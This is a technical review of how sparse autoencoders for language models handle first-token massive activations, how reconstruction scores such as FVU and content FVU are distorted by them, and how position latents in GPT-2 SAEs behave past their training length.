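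Rescaling each vector to the same norm keeps every token and gives each equal weight. The first token's share of the total squared norm drops to 0.1% in a 1,024-token context and 0.8% in a 128-token one. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 normalise each vector this way, according to Delisle and Tan. The method has some theoretical support, since the blocks of most current models rescale their input anyway.

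However, rescaling a vector that contains a massive activation leaves its other coordinates close to zero. Suppose the first token's vector consists of one coordinate near 3,000 and a remainder of norm 100. After rescaling, the remainder holds about 0.1% of the squared norm, so an SAE can ignore it and still score almost perfectly on that token. The remainder also has little effect on blocks in the middle layers. In Llama and Qwen models, though, a late layer cancels the massive activation, and the remainder then makes up much more of the vector. Users also have to store the original norm separately, because they need it to put a reconstruction back into the model.

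For a new suite of SAEs, a sensible default would be to keep BOS in the model's input but discard its activations, along with any others whose norm exceeds a stated multiple of the layer's median. The scaling factor should be computed from the remaining tokens. Publishing the multiple, the share of tokens removed at each layer and a sample of them would take little effort and help readers distinguish a gap in the model from a gap in the SAE's training data. Anyone interested in sinks could train a second, small SAE on the discarded activations.

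### How long vectors take slots under BatchTopK

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that pools the limit on active latents over a batch. For $B$ tokens, the SAE computes every latent's score on every token, keeps the $KB$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. This lets the SAE use more than $K$ latents on complicated tokens and fewer on simple ones. McDougall and colleagues typically train their multi-layer models this way, then convert them to fixed thresholds.

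The trouble is that scores from different tokens compete directly. Leaving out the constant term, latent $i$'s score is

$$\langle \mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{x}\rangle = \|\mathbf{e}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{x}\|\cos(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{x})$$

where $\mathbf{e}_i$ is its encoder direction. If one token's vector is 30 times longer than another's, every latent scores 30 times higher on it for the same cosine.

For a rough estimate, take the norms from the worked example, a model with 4,096 coordinates, and an SAE with 65,536 latents that point in random directions, as they might before training. Let $K$ be 80 and the batch 4,096 tokens, which on average includes four first tokens from 1,024-token contexts. Each first token would then activate about 30,000 latents. The four would use more than a third of the batch's slots, leaving ordinary tokens with about 51 latents each instead of 80. Training works against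 this imbalance, since most of those 30,000 latents only add error.

Under ordinary TopK, a token's norm multiplies all its scores equally, so it doesn't change their ranking or reduce how many latents other tokens can use. The norm still affects the loss, and a larger norm makes the selected activations larger.

### Cosine-scored SAEs

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, a spotlight paper at an ICML 2026 workshop on interpretability, keep all the tokens and change the score. A latent responds mainly to the direction of the vector:

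$$s_i(\mathbf{x}) = e^{\beta}\,\|\mathbf{x}_c\|^{a}\cos(\mathbf{x}_c, \mathbf{e}_i) + b_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_c$ is the input minus the decoder's constant vector, and $\beta$ and the exponent $a$ are learned. The score is the usual inner product, up to a constant factor, when $a = 1$, and doesn't depend on the norm when $a = 0$. Naihin and Stambler initialize $a$ at zero and learn either one exponent for the whole SAE or a shared base plus a small offset for each latent. They suggest that a latent for position might need to depend more on the norm than one for meaning, which is one reason for the separate offsets.

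The exponent is needed because the decoder has to rebuild the vector at its full length. In a short run at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, an SAE with plain cosine scores explained 0.9% of the variance, and 97% of its latents never fired. Adding the constant factor $e^{\beta}$ raised the variance explained to 45%, but 76% still never fired.

Naihin and Stambler argue that the norm can be ignored because it has little effect on the model's predictions. They took random pairs of tokens in Qwen3-8B and swapped either the directions or the norms of their vectors. Swapping directions changed the predictions 87 to 2,560 times as much as swapping norms, depending on the layer. The norm still has an indirect effect, because a block's update turns a long vector less than a short one. The ratio grew with depth, which they attribute to there being fewer layers left for this effect to occur in.

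The main experiment used layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, 500 million tokens of web text, 65,536 latents and BatchTopK with $K = 80$. The central measure, single-latent probing, is the accuracy of a simple classifier on each of eight labelled datasets when it uses only the latent that best predicts the label.

| | Inner product | Cosine, one exponent | Cosine, exponent per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
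| Single-latent probing accuracy | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.813 |
| Latents with a predictive text explanation | 20.1% | 21.3% | 19.2% |
| Average exponent after training | 1 (fixed) | 0.26 | 0.08 |

With an exponent per latent, probing accuracy rose from 0.644 to 0.992 for identifying a text's language and from 0.515 to 0.813 for identifying a programming language. It hardly changed for product categories, and fell from 0.915 to 0.880 for the sentiment of product reviews. Text explanations were about equally accurate at predicting where a latent fires in all three SAEs, so cosine scoring offers no obvious help with labelling.

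An exponent of 0.26 greatly reduces the advantage of long vectors. In the worked example, the first token's scores would be about 2.4 times an ordinary token's at the same cosine, instead of 30 times. Sink latents should remain, though, because tokens with the same massive activation point in almost the same direction, and a latent aligned with that direction would still fire on them. The change should mainly stop unrelated latents from firing on these tokens.

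#### What the unmatched latents respond to

Naihin and Stambler compared the inner-product SAE with the one that had an exponent per latent. They matched two latents if they pointed in similar directions and their activations were correlated. Only 8,661 of the inner-product SAE's 64,450 live latents had a match. The other 55,789, which they call norm detectors, fired mostly on long vectors, with 86% of their activations in the quarter of tokens with the largest norms. When they limited both SAEs to the matched latents, the gap in probing shrank from 14.9 percentage points to 2.0. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from latents that the inner-product SAE never learns.

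Many of these norm detectors may be sink latents. The vectors they fired on had a mean norm of 9,689, about 48 times the average for all tokens. That is much more than the normal spread between words and looks like massive activations, which Qwen3-8B has at layer 18 and which the Qwen team filtered out of its own training data. If so, some of the damage that Naihin and Stambler attribute to inner products comes from a small set of tokens that a norm filter would have removed. Training an inner-product SAE on filtered data and comparing it with the cosine version would show how much of the damage comes from those tokens.

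The inner-product SAE's output was on average 9.5 times as long as its input on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms. An output that long has a squared error at least 72 times the input's squared norm. Errors that large on a quarter of tokens are hard to reconcile with an SAE that explains 77% of the variance overall. Naihin and Stambler point out that the two scores divide by different variances, but that does not make the errors smaller. The scores may come from different samples of tokens, for example with and without first positions.

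#### Training or reading

One of the paper's tests counts against its conclusion about unlearned latents. The test swapped the score in trained SAEs without retraining them. An inner-product SAE scored 0.694 on probing when read normally and 0.763 when read with cosine scores, almost the same as an SAE trained with cosine scores (0.766). The cosine SAE fell to 0.698 when read with inner products. The inner-product SAE must have already contained most of the useful directions, but the token's norm obscured them when the SAE was read. The matching rule could have hidden this because it required activations to correlate, and the choice of score changes the activations even where the directions agree. In a sample of 1,000 latents, 31% had a counterpart with a similar direction, compared with about 13% under the full rule.

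Someone with an existing inner-product SAE can try using cosine scores to find concepts without training anything. Replacing inner products with cosine scores is unsuitable for reconstruction, since it reduced the variance explained from 0.709 to 0.599.

Reweighting the loss so that long and short vectors had equal influence on training closed only 1.9 to 6.8% of the gap in probing. Correcting the loss while keeping the inner product is therefore unlikely to bring the same gains as cosine scoring. Cosine scoring leaves the squared-error loss unchanged, however, so a first token with norm 3,000 still adds as much to the loss as 900 ordinary tokens when the relative errors are equal.

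#### How far the results extend

The abstract ICML lists for *Size Doesn't Matter* attributes the problem to BatchTopK, but the full paper makes a broader claim about inner products. With ordinary TopK, where tokens don't compete for slots, probing accuracy was 0.731 for inner products and 0.802 for cosine scores. This supports the broader claim, but 92% of the inner-product SAE's latents were dead, compared with 6% of the cosine SAE's, so the two SAEs differed in more than how they scored latents.

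The size of the gain is uncertain. Naihin and Stambler report probing accuracies of 0.530, 0.694 and 0.731 for three separate runs of an inner-product SAE at layer 18 (BatchTopK, 50 million tokens, 65,536 latents, $K = 80$). That spread is larger than the headline improvement and far larger than the variation between random seeds they report for the main experiment. Cosine scoring was ahead in all three comparisons, by 7 to 12 points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

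The claim that training never leads to the inner product also may not hold for longer training runs. No latent's exponent went above 0.5, but the exponents started at zero and were still changing. At layer 27, their average was about 0.01 after 5 million tokens, 0.11 after 50 million and 0.36 after 500 million. Gemma Scope trained its SAEs on at least 4 billion tokens.

On Gemma 2 2B, the gain in probing was only 3.4 points. In three older models that use LayerNorm, a form of normalisation that also subtracts the mean, the gain disappeared in the deep layers. Naihin and Stambler tried the method with JumpReLU, the activation function of both Gemma Scope suites, but their 50-million-token runs ended with thousands of active latents per token instead of about 80, so the method remains untested with that activation function.

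## Measuring reconstruction with and without the first token

The standard measure of how well an SAE rebuilds a model's activations is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). It adds up the SAE's squared error over all tokens $t$ and divides by the error of a trivial substitute that outputs the average activation $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ every time:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \|\mathbf{x}_t-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|\mathbf{x}_t-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}$$

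An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than predicting the average activation, and a bad SAE can score above 1. Many papers instead report variance explained, which is 1 minus the FVU. The numerator and denominator of the FVU are both sums of squares, so a token with a very long activation vector affects them disproportionately, as it does the training loss. Including or excluding that token can change the score more than the quality of the SAE does.

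### How one token changes the score

In the earlier example, ordinary tokens have a norm of 100 and the first token has a norm of 3,000. In a 128-token context where the ordinary activations average zero, an SAE could reconstruct the first token exactly but leave 40% of the variance of the other 127 tokens unexplained. Its squared error would be 40% of 1,270,000, or 508,000. The variance of all 128 tokens adds up to about 10,200,000, so the FVU would be only 5%.

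| | First token dropped | 1,024-token context | 128-token context |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE that misses 40% of ordinary tokens' variance | 40% | 21% | 5% |
| SAE that rebuilds the first token and outputs zero elsewhere | 100% | 53% | 12% |

With short contexts, the SAE in the bottom row would score 88% variance explained, even though it has learned nothing about the text. Including the first token can also make a good SAE score poorly. An SAE that reconstructs every ordinary token perfectly but misses 40% of the first token's squared norm would have an FVU of about 35% in the short context.

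### Total and content FVU

Delisle and Tan deal with this by removing a direction from the score instead of a token. The direction is the first principal component (PC1), the one along which the activations vary most. In models with massive activations, it points roughly from the ordinary tokens towards the very long vectors. If $\mathbf{v}_1$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the matrix $P_\perp = I - \mathbf{v}_1\mathbf{v}_1^\top$ removes it, and

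$$\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} = \frac{\sum_t \|P_\perp(\mathbf{x}_t-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t)\|^2}{\sum_t \|P_\perp(\mathbf{x}_t-\bar{\mathbf{x}})\|^2}$$

The ordinary FVU, which they call total FVU, is a weighted average of the error along PC1 and the error everywhere else. With $w_1$ for PC1's share of the variance,

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

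An SAE trained on the long vectors usually rebuilds PC1 almost exactly, so the first term nearly vanishes:

$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

In the 128-token example, PC1 accounts for about 87.5% of the variance, so the ratio is 8. Multiplying the misleading 5% by 8 recovers 40%. For the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained, the approximation was within 0.2% of the measured ratio.

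Despite its name, content FVU includes every token. It counts the first token with one direction removed, so an SAE's errors on that token in all other directions still affect the score.

### SAEs trained with the first token included

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, using 5 million tokens of WikiText-103. They cut each passage to 128 tokens and kept BOS wherever the tokenizer adds it. Each SAE had four times as many latents as the model has dimensions, with 64 active per token. The table shows the results for nine of the models on 200,000 test tokens.

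| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 26 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 22 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 14 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 5.5 |
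| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

By total FVU, the Qwen SAE is the best of the nine by a factor of 12. By content FVU, it is the worst.

Comparisons between layers of one model have the same problem. In Pythia-160M, PC1's share of the variance is 10% after layer 0, 93% after layer 4 and 45% after layer 10. If SAEs at these layers all had a content FVU of 20%, their total FVUs would be about 18%, 1% and 11%. A plot of total FVU by layer would make the middle of the model look much easier to reconstruct, even though only the size of the massive activations differed.

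Total FVU can even favour the wrong training method. Delisle and Tan whitened the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B, which means rescaling them so that no direction varies much more than the others. Total FVU rose from 0.0004 to 0.0010, but content FVU fell from 0.323 to 0.196, and the model predicted text better when the SAE's output replaced its activations (a loss of 2.465, compared with 2.505 without whitening). Lower content FVU doesn't always mean better predictions, though. For GPT-2, whitening slightly improved content FVU but made the model's predictions worse.

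A method called bypass trains SAEs on activations with PC1 removed, then adds PC1 back to the output. It reduced content FVU by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1 to 5% in the other models. Part of the reason is that the standard SAEs wasted latents. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 latents active on a very long vector were partly aligned with PC1. Bypass stores one extra number per token, but an SAE with 63 active latents plus that number kept 99% of the improvement in Qwen-2.5-7B and 68 to 80% in the three other models tested.

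#### Many ways to rebuild one vector

A low error on the first token reveals little about which latents produced it. Suppose the vector to rebuild is $a\mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{v}$ has length 1. One latent with decoder direction $\mathbf{v}$ can do this. So can two latents with the directions

$$\mathbf{d}_\pm = \cos\theta\,\mathbf{v} \pm \sin\theta\,\mathbf{u}$$

if each has activation $a/(2\cos\theta)$, because the two $\mathbf{u}$ parts cancel. Here $\mathbf{u}$ can be any direction perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$, and $\theta$ any angle below 90 degrees. This gives infinitely many perfect solutions, and the TopK loss does not prefer any of them.

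In practice, each training run produces a mostly different set of latents for rebuilding PC1. Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 latents per SAE, which they call tiles, that jointly rebuild PC1. At most 2.6% of tiles had a close match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with 47 to 66% of all latents, depending on the model.

Tiles also look very important in tests that remove one latent at a time. Removing one of the pair above leaves the other's $\mathbf{u}$ part uncancelled, which can harm the model's predictions even if neither latent represents anything useful. When Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's latents by how much removing each one harmed predictions, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run. They later excluded the first position from the ranking loss, without changing the SAEs, and the share of the top 50 with a match rose from 5.5% to 70%.

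FVU cannot detect this instability. The two tilted latents need a combined activation of $a/\cos\theta$, while a single aligned latent needs only $a$, so penalising activation size favours aligned latents. Adding such a penalty in GPT-2 raised the share of matched latents in the top 50 from 6% to 95%, but total FVU stayed at 0.0048 and content FVU moved only from 0.1394 to 0.1387.

### Results for the released suites

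Delisle and Tan also measured 44 SAEs from four releases on WikiText-103, again with 128-token contexts. For Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope, they excluded special tokens, following the suites' rule. They tested Qwen Scope and an SAE for Pythia separately.

| Release | Model and layer | L0 | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 16k latents | Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 76 | 0.186 | 0.197 | 1.06 |
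| Gemma Scope, 16k latents | Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | 127 | 0.181 | 0.282 | 1.56 |
| Gemma Scope 2, 16k latents | Gemma 3 1B, layer 13 | 61 | 0.124 | 0.274 | 2.20 |
| Llama Scope, 32k latents | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 6 | 31 | 0.404 | 0.411 | 1.02 |
| Llama Scope, 32k latents | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 32 | 0.371 | 0.378 | 1.02 |
| OpenAI, 32k latents | GPT-2, layer 8 | 32 | 0.177 | 0.182 | 1.03 |

Llama Scope's ratio is near 1 because Llama's massive activations are mostly on the BOS token, which the score excludes. Without that token, PC1 is one direction among many. Delisle and Tan's SAE for layer 16 of the same model has a total FVU of 0.008, so the Llama Scope SAE seems about 45 times worse by that measure. Its content FVU is about 1.5 times worse, at 0.378 compared with 0.255 for Delisle and Tan's SAE.

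Even that comparison disadvantages Llama Scope. Delisle and Tan trained their SAE on WikiText and used 64 latents per token. He et al. trained the Llama Scope SAEs on a broad mixture of text and set $K$ to 50, but on WikiText these SAEs used only 29 to 35 latents per token, which probably raised their error.

Gemma Scope's median ratio is only 1.05, but the ratio varies by layer. In the middle of Gemma 2 9B, it is 1.56 even without special tokens, so excluding BOS does not remove every dominant direction. In Gemma Scope 2, the median is 2.1, and PC1 accounts for about half the variance at layers 7 and 13. This fits the earlier finding that some Gemma 3 models have massive activations on ordinary words. Delisle and Tan tested Gemma Scope 2 only on the 1B model, so the ratio may differ for larger models.

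For OpenAI's GPT-2 SAE, the ratio is 1.03 on the rescaled vectors that it takes as input, but 10.9 on the original activations.

#### The effect of context length

The released SAE for layer 6 of Pythia-160M shows the effect of context length in a real model.

| Context | Tokens scored | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | All | 0.024 | 0.194 |
| 128 | All but the first | 0.040 | 0.203 |
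| 512 | All | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 512 | All but the first | 0.086 | 0.191 |
| 2,049 | All | 0.119 | 0.178 |

For the same SAE, total FVU is five times higher in the longest context than in the shortest, while content FVU hardly changes. Dropping the first token helps less in Pythia than in Llama because Pythia also has very long vectors at other positions. Pythia's headline ratio of 1.49 comes from the 2,049-token contexts. The ratio is 8.1 at 128 tokens, so the headline figure is not directly comparable with the ratios for the other releases.

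#### Norm cutoffs for Qwen Scope

The Qwen team excluded vectors with extremely large norms from training but did not publish a cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried removing tokens whose vectors had norms above 5, 10 or 20 times the median. The table gives their results for three Qwen3-8B SAEs, each with 65,536 latents and $K = 50$.

| Layer | All tokens, total / content FVU | Cutoff of 5 or 10 | Cutoff of 20 |
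|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.02 / 178 | 0.240 / 0.247 | 0.240 / 0.247 |
| 18 | 0.225 / 20.8 | 0.33 / 0.34 | 0.33 / 0.34 |
| 30 | 0.074 / 0.295 | 0.28 / 0.31 | 0.074 / 0.295 |

At layers 7 and 18, all three cutoffs remove the same 0.8% of tokens, close to one in 128, so they probably remove little besides first tokens. At layer 30, cutoffs of 5 and 10 still work, but a cutoff of 20 removes nothing, so the very long vectors there must be between 10 and 20 times the median length. A cutoff therefore needs checking at each layer, even when it is set as a multiple of the median.

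The very high content FVUs of 178 and 20.8 come from fewer than 1% of the tokens. The SAEs reconstruct ordinary tokens reasonably well but make huge errors on first tokens, in many directions besides PC1. Removing PC1 from the score is therefore not enough for an SAE that never trained on the long vectors. Its score has to exclude the tokens with those vectors.

At layer 30, by contrast, the content FVU is a normal 0.295 with every token included, and the decomposition above implies that the SAE rebuilds PC1 almost perfectly. An SAE would be unlikely to do that on vectors it had never seen, so the Qwen team's filter probably removed first tokens at layers 7 and 18 but kept them at layer 30.

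Delisle and Tan's filtering experiments support this reading. They trained a GPT-2 SAE without tokens whose norm was more than ten times the median. On the remaining tokens, the filtered SAE did slightly better than a standard SAE, with a total FVU of 0.093 versus 0.094. On all tokens, its total FVU was 3.5, and putting its output into the model raised the prediction loss to 5.32, compared with 4.11 for the standard SAE. Leaving the original activations in place at the filtered tokens avoids this damage.

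### Which mean to subtract

Long vectors can still distort the score after they are dropped from it if the mean includes them. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan scored a standard SAE only on tokens below the cutoff, and its total FVU was 0.014 while its content FVU was 0.278. A likely reason is that they took the mean from all the training tokens. A few enormous vectors shift that mean towards them, so every ordinary token is displaced from it in the same direction. An SAE can easily reconstruct this shared displacement, and total FVU counts it as explained variance.

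In the worked example, the mean of all 128 tokens is only 23 units from zero, so the effect is small. If the first token's norm were 30,000, the mean would be 234 units from zero, more than twice the length of an ordinary vector. An SAE that missed 40% of the content would then have an FVU of about 6%, even with the first token excluded from the score. Computing the mean from only the scored tokens would raise the FVU to 40%.

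For Llama Scope, He and colleagues don't subtract a mean at all. They define explained variance as

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\|\mathbf{x}\|_2^2}$$

The denominator in Llama Scope's explained variance is the raw squared norm, which, averaged over tokens, equals the variance plus the squared length of the mean. If the mean accounted for half of the squared norm, an SAE with an FVU of 40% would have an explained variance of 80% by this definition, rather than 60%. Outputting the mean for every token would score 50% rather than zero. Excluding BOS does not solve this, since ordinary activations can also have a large mean. Llama Scope's explained variance is therefore not comparable with 1 minus the FVU of another suite.

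The result also depends on how the ratio is averaged. Averaging the per-token ratios weights every token equally, while dividing the total error by the total squared norm gives more weight to tokens with longer vectors.

### Error by position in Gemma Scope

Lieberum and colleagues measured how reconstruction error changes through a 1,024-token sequence. Their main results are for SAEs with 131,000 latents in the middle of Gemma 2 9B. They excluded special tokens, so the error at early positions is the error on ordinary words just after BOS.

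In all three kinds of SAE, the error starts near zero and rises quickly over the first few tokens. It then develops differently:

- For SAEs on attention output, it keeps rising but is almost flat after about 100 tokens.
- For SAEs on feed-forward output, it peaks around the tenth token and then falls slightly.
- For SAEs on the residual stream, it keeps rising and levels off more slowly than for attention.

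Other layers, widths, sparsity settings and models gave similar curves. Lieberum and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that attention matters most when there is a lot of earlier text to draw on, whereas feed-forward blocks do more local work, such as recognising short word sequences.

The error is probably also low at the start because the SAE has far fewer distinct vectors to rebuild there than at later positions. Because of the causal mask, the vector just after BOS depends only on BOS and one word, so each word in the vocabulary always produces the same vector there. One position later, the vector depends on two words. The curves also show squared error without dividing by the variance at each position, so activations that vary less would have a lower error even if the SAE were no better at rebuilding them. Computing FVU separately at each position would show how much of the rise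 remains after accounting for variance.

Lieberum and colleagues also measured how much the model's prediction loss increases when the SAE's output replaces the original activations. The increase seemed slightly smaller for the first few tokens, particularly with residual-stream SAEs, but the measurements were too noisy for a firm conclusion.

An SAE could therefore seem better on short texts than on long ones, even with the first token excluded. The effect may not appear in every measure. In the Pythia results above, for example, content FVU was slightly lower in longer contexts.

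### Llama Scope on long contexts

He and colleagues also tested Llama Scope on texts longer than the 1,024 tokens used in training. They took 166 documents from L-Eval, a benchmark for long texts, and cut each to 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the average squared error was 0.0086, 12% higher than on the training data. L0 rose from 50 to 55. The error had roughly stopped growing by the end.

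This decline is mild compared with that of GPT-2 SAEs, which can fail badly past their training length. The true decline is probably a little more than 12%, because the extra active latents should have reduced the error. L-Eval also differs from the training data in both subject matter and length. Comparing the first and last 1,024 tokens of the same documents would better separate the effects of the two.

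### What to report

A useful report of an SAE's reconstruction should state:

- which tokens it scores, the rule for excluding the others, and the share excluded at each layer
- the length of the contexts, and whether the model's input began with BOS
- whether the denominator is the variance or the raw squared norm, which tokens the mean comes from, and whether the vectors were rescaled
- total FVU, content FVU and PC1's share of the variance, all for the same tokens
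- L0 on those tokens
- the relative error on the excluded tokens, as a separate number
- the increase in the model's prediction loss, and whether the excluded tokens kept their original activations in that test.

The best single score to report is FVU on content tokens, with the mean computed from those same tokens. Also reporting PC1's share of the variance lets readers estimate how much error the score still hides.

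## Finding latents that encode absolute position

Reconstruction scores describe an SAE as a whole, so finding the latents that respond to position takes a separate search. The easiest place to start is GPT-2 Small before its first block, where each activation is exactly a token embedding plus a position embedding and doesn't depend on earlier tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 128 positions, the SAE has 6,432,896 possible inputs, few enough for a researcher to check them all.

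For *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, Bilal Chughtai and Yeu-Tong Lau looked for latents that encode absolute position in one of twelve SAEs that Bloom (2024) released in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Bloom trained this ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty on 300 million tokens of web text in 128-token contexts. It explains 99.15% of the variance with about 12 active latents per token, which is good by the usual measures.

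### The position score

For token $t$ at position $p$, latent $i$ has the activation

$$f_i(t,p) = \text{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{e}_i^\top\mathbf{x}_{\text{tok}}(t) + \mathbf{e}_i^\top\mathbf{x}_{\text{pos}}(p) + b_i\big)$$

where $\mathbf{e}_i$ is its encoder direction and $b_i$ a constant. In a position latent, the first term hardly changes from token to token. Chughtai and Lau average each latent over the whole vocabulary $V$ at each position, then take the highest of these averages as its position score:

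$$s_i = \max_p\, \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{t \in V} f_i(t,p)$$

Here is the calculation for two invented latents, with three tokens and four positions.

| Latent and token | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "the" | 0 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| A, "cat" | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A, "sat" | 0 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **A, average** | 0 | **2.0** | 1.0 | 0 |
| B, "the" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
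| B, "cat" | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| B, "sat" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **B, average** | **2.0** | **2.0** | **2.0** | **2.0** |

Both latents score 2.0, although B responds only to "cat" and ignores position. With a real vocabulary this is rarely a problem, because a latent that fires at 6.0 on one token in 50,257 averages about 0.0001. But a latent that fires on every token beginning with a space could still score highly. Chughtai and Lau guarded against such cases by checking that their high-scoring latents varied little between tokens at the same position. Another safeguard is to measure the share of a latent's variance that position explains, which is 99.5% for A and zero for B.

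### What the search found

Position scores fell off quickly after about 50 latents. Together, the ranges of these latents span the 128-token context. Some of the first few positions each have several dedicated latents, which fire more strongly than the latents for later positions.

Position latents and token latents had almost no overlap. Chughtai and Lau expected this before the first block, where the model has only added the position and token embeddings together, but they don't expect it to hold in later layers, where attention mixes positional and token information.

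### Why one latent covers several positions

The SAE has more than enough latents to give every position its own. But GPT-2's vectors for neighbouring positions are very similar, and Chughtai and Lau argue that the sparsity penalty discourages near-duplicate latents.

Duplicate latents for nearly parallel position vectors would reduce the error very little. If two position vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of $c$, a single latent pointing halfway between them misses only $(1-c)/2$ of each vector's squared norm. At a cosine of 0.99, that is 0.5%. A second latent could remove at most this error, and its encoder would have to distinguish two almost identical inputs to keep both latents from firing at both positions. At a cosine of 0.8, the shared latent misses 10%, so a separate one helps more. The vectors for early positions are more spread out, which fits the finding that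 those positions get dedicated latents.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows the same behaviour in a simpler setting, where ReLU SAEs are trained to reconstruct points on a circle under an L1 penalty. Each latent fires on an arc, and extra latents slightly reduce the loss by dividing the circle more finely. A wider SAE for GPT-2 might therefore have more position latents with narrower ranges. Chughtai and Lau also predict that the number of position latents would change with SAE width, so the count of 50 is a property of this SAE rather than of GPT-2.

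### Failure beyond the training length

GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens, but this SAE was trained only on the position vectors for the first 128. When Chughtai and Lau extended their plots past those positions, the position latents fired again far outside their usual ranges. As a result, the SAE's output for a late position contains directions that belong to much earlier positions.

The shape of the position embedding probably explains this. Cho (2025), in *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, found support for an earlier claim that GPT-2's position vectors lie along a helix, with roughly two turns visible in the plots. Before the ReLU, a latent's response to position is a linear function of the position vector, so it rises and falls like a wave along the helix. Chughtai and Lau found nearly sinusoidal curves. Each wave rises above zero only once within the first 128 positions,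 but it could do so again at later positions.

Token latents also fail, because their activations include the position term $\mathbf{e}_i^\top\mathbf{x}_{\text{pos}}(p)$. Training keeps that term from causing many false activations at the first 128 positions but doesn't limit it at position 600. One latent that should fire on arrows such as "->" also fires on the fragment "leep" late in a text.

Past the training length, the SAE's reconstruction error is significantly higher than that of a random vector with a similar norm. In 768 dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the target, so its squared error is about twice the target's squared norm, which is twice the error of an SAE that always outputs zero.

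*Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (Anders, 2024) measured the failure in all twelve of Bloom's SAEs, using 100,000 tokens in full-length contexts. L0, squared error and the increase in the model's prediction loss were reasonable up to position 128, then rose sharply. Layers 1 to 4 were the worst affected. The activation vectors were slightly shorter at late positions, so unusually long vectors did not cause the failure.

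Before the first block, the unseen position vectors are almost certainly the cause, because the input contains only token and position vectors, and the SAE was trained on the same tokens. This is less certain in later layers. Anders found that activations there are about ten times larger, so the original position vector is only a small part of the SAE's input. The blocks may have added more position information by then, but they have also added much other information that could differ in long texts.

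Chughtai and Lau suggest that fine-tuning on a small number of longer contexts might be enough to fix the problem. Before the first block, the position vector is known, so an exact alternative is to subtract it, train the SAE on the token part alone, and add it back after decoding. That would also remove the position latents, so it would be better for cataloguing meanings than for studying position.

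### Why rotary models seem spared

Rotary models add no position vector to the residual stream, so a longer text doesn't automatically introduce a component that was absent from the SAE's training data. Chughtai and Lau report that SAEs for Pythia, which uses rotary embeddings, don't seem to have the same problem. The evidence for Pythia is limited. One informal comparison from early 2024 tested a single SAE from the first layer of Pythia-70M. That SAE was trained on left-padded texts of varying length, so either the varied texts or the rotary embeddings could explain the better result.

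Llama Scope provides stronger evidence. It reports a 12% rise in error on long texts after an eightfold increase in length, the same ratio as going from 128 to 1,024 tokens in GPT-2. However, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2 differ in much more than their position schemes, and their SAEs differ too. Isolating the cause would require training two models that differ only in whether they use learned or rotary position embeddings, then training the same kind of SAE on each.

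### Position latents across GPT-2's early layers

After the first block, each activation depends on all the earlier tokens, so researchers can't list every input and have to average over a sample of texts instead. Cho did this for all twelve layers of GPT-2 Small, using Bloom's SAEs and a set of new TopK SAEs, but averaged over all latents at each position instead of scoring each latent separately.

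With the first token excluded, the average activation in the TopK SAEs rose and fell twice along the context in most layers and four times in layers 1 to 3. The pattern vanished when Cho set the position embeddings to zero or shuffled them. Both changes made the model's predictions worse, which somewhat weakens the evidence that the embeddings cause the pattern, but shuffling did less damage and still removed it.

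Cho hypothesizes that a separate set of position latents in the early layers causes the doubled frequency. In Bloom's SAEs, the latents in layers 0 to 3 do split into groups with high and low activations. But the new TopK SAE for layer 0 shows no such split, and Cho acknowledges that latents for single tokens could produce such a split. Cho calls all of this reasoning speculative.

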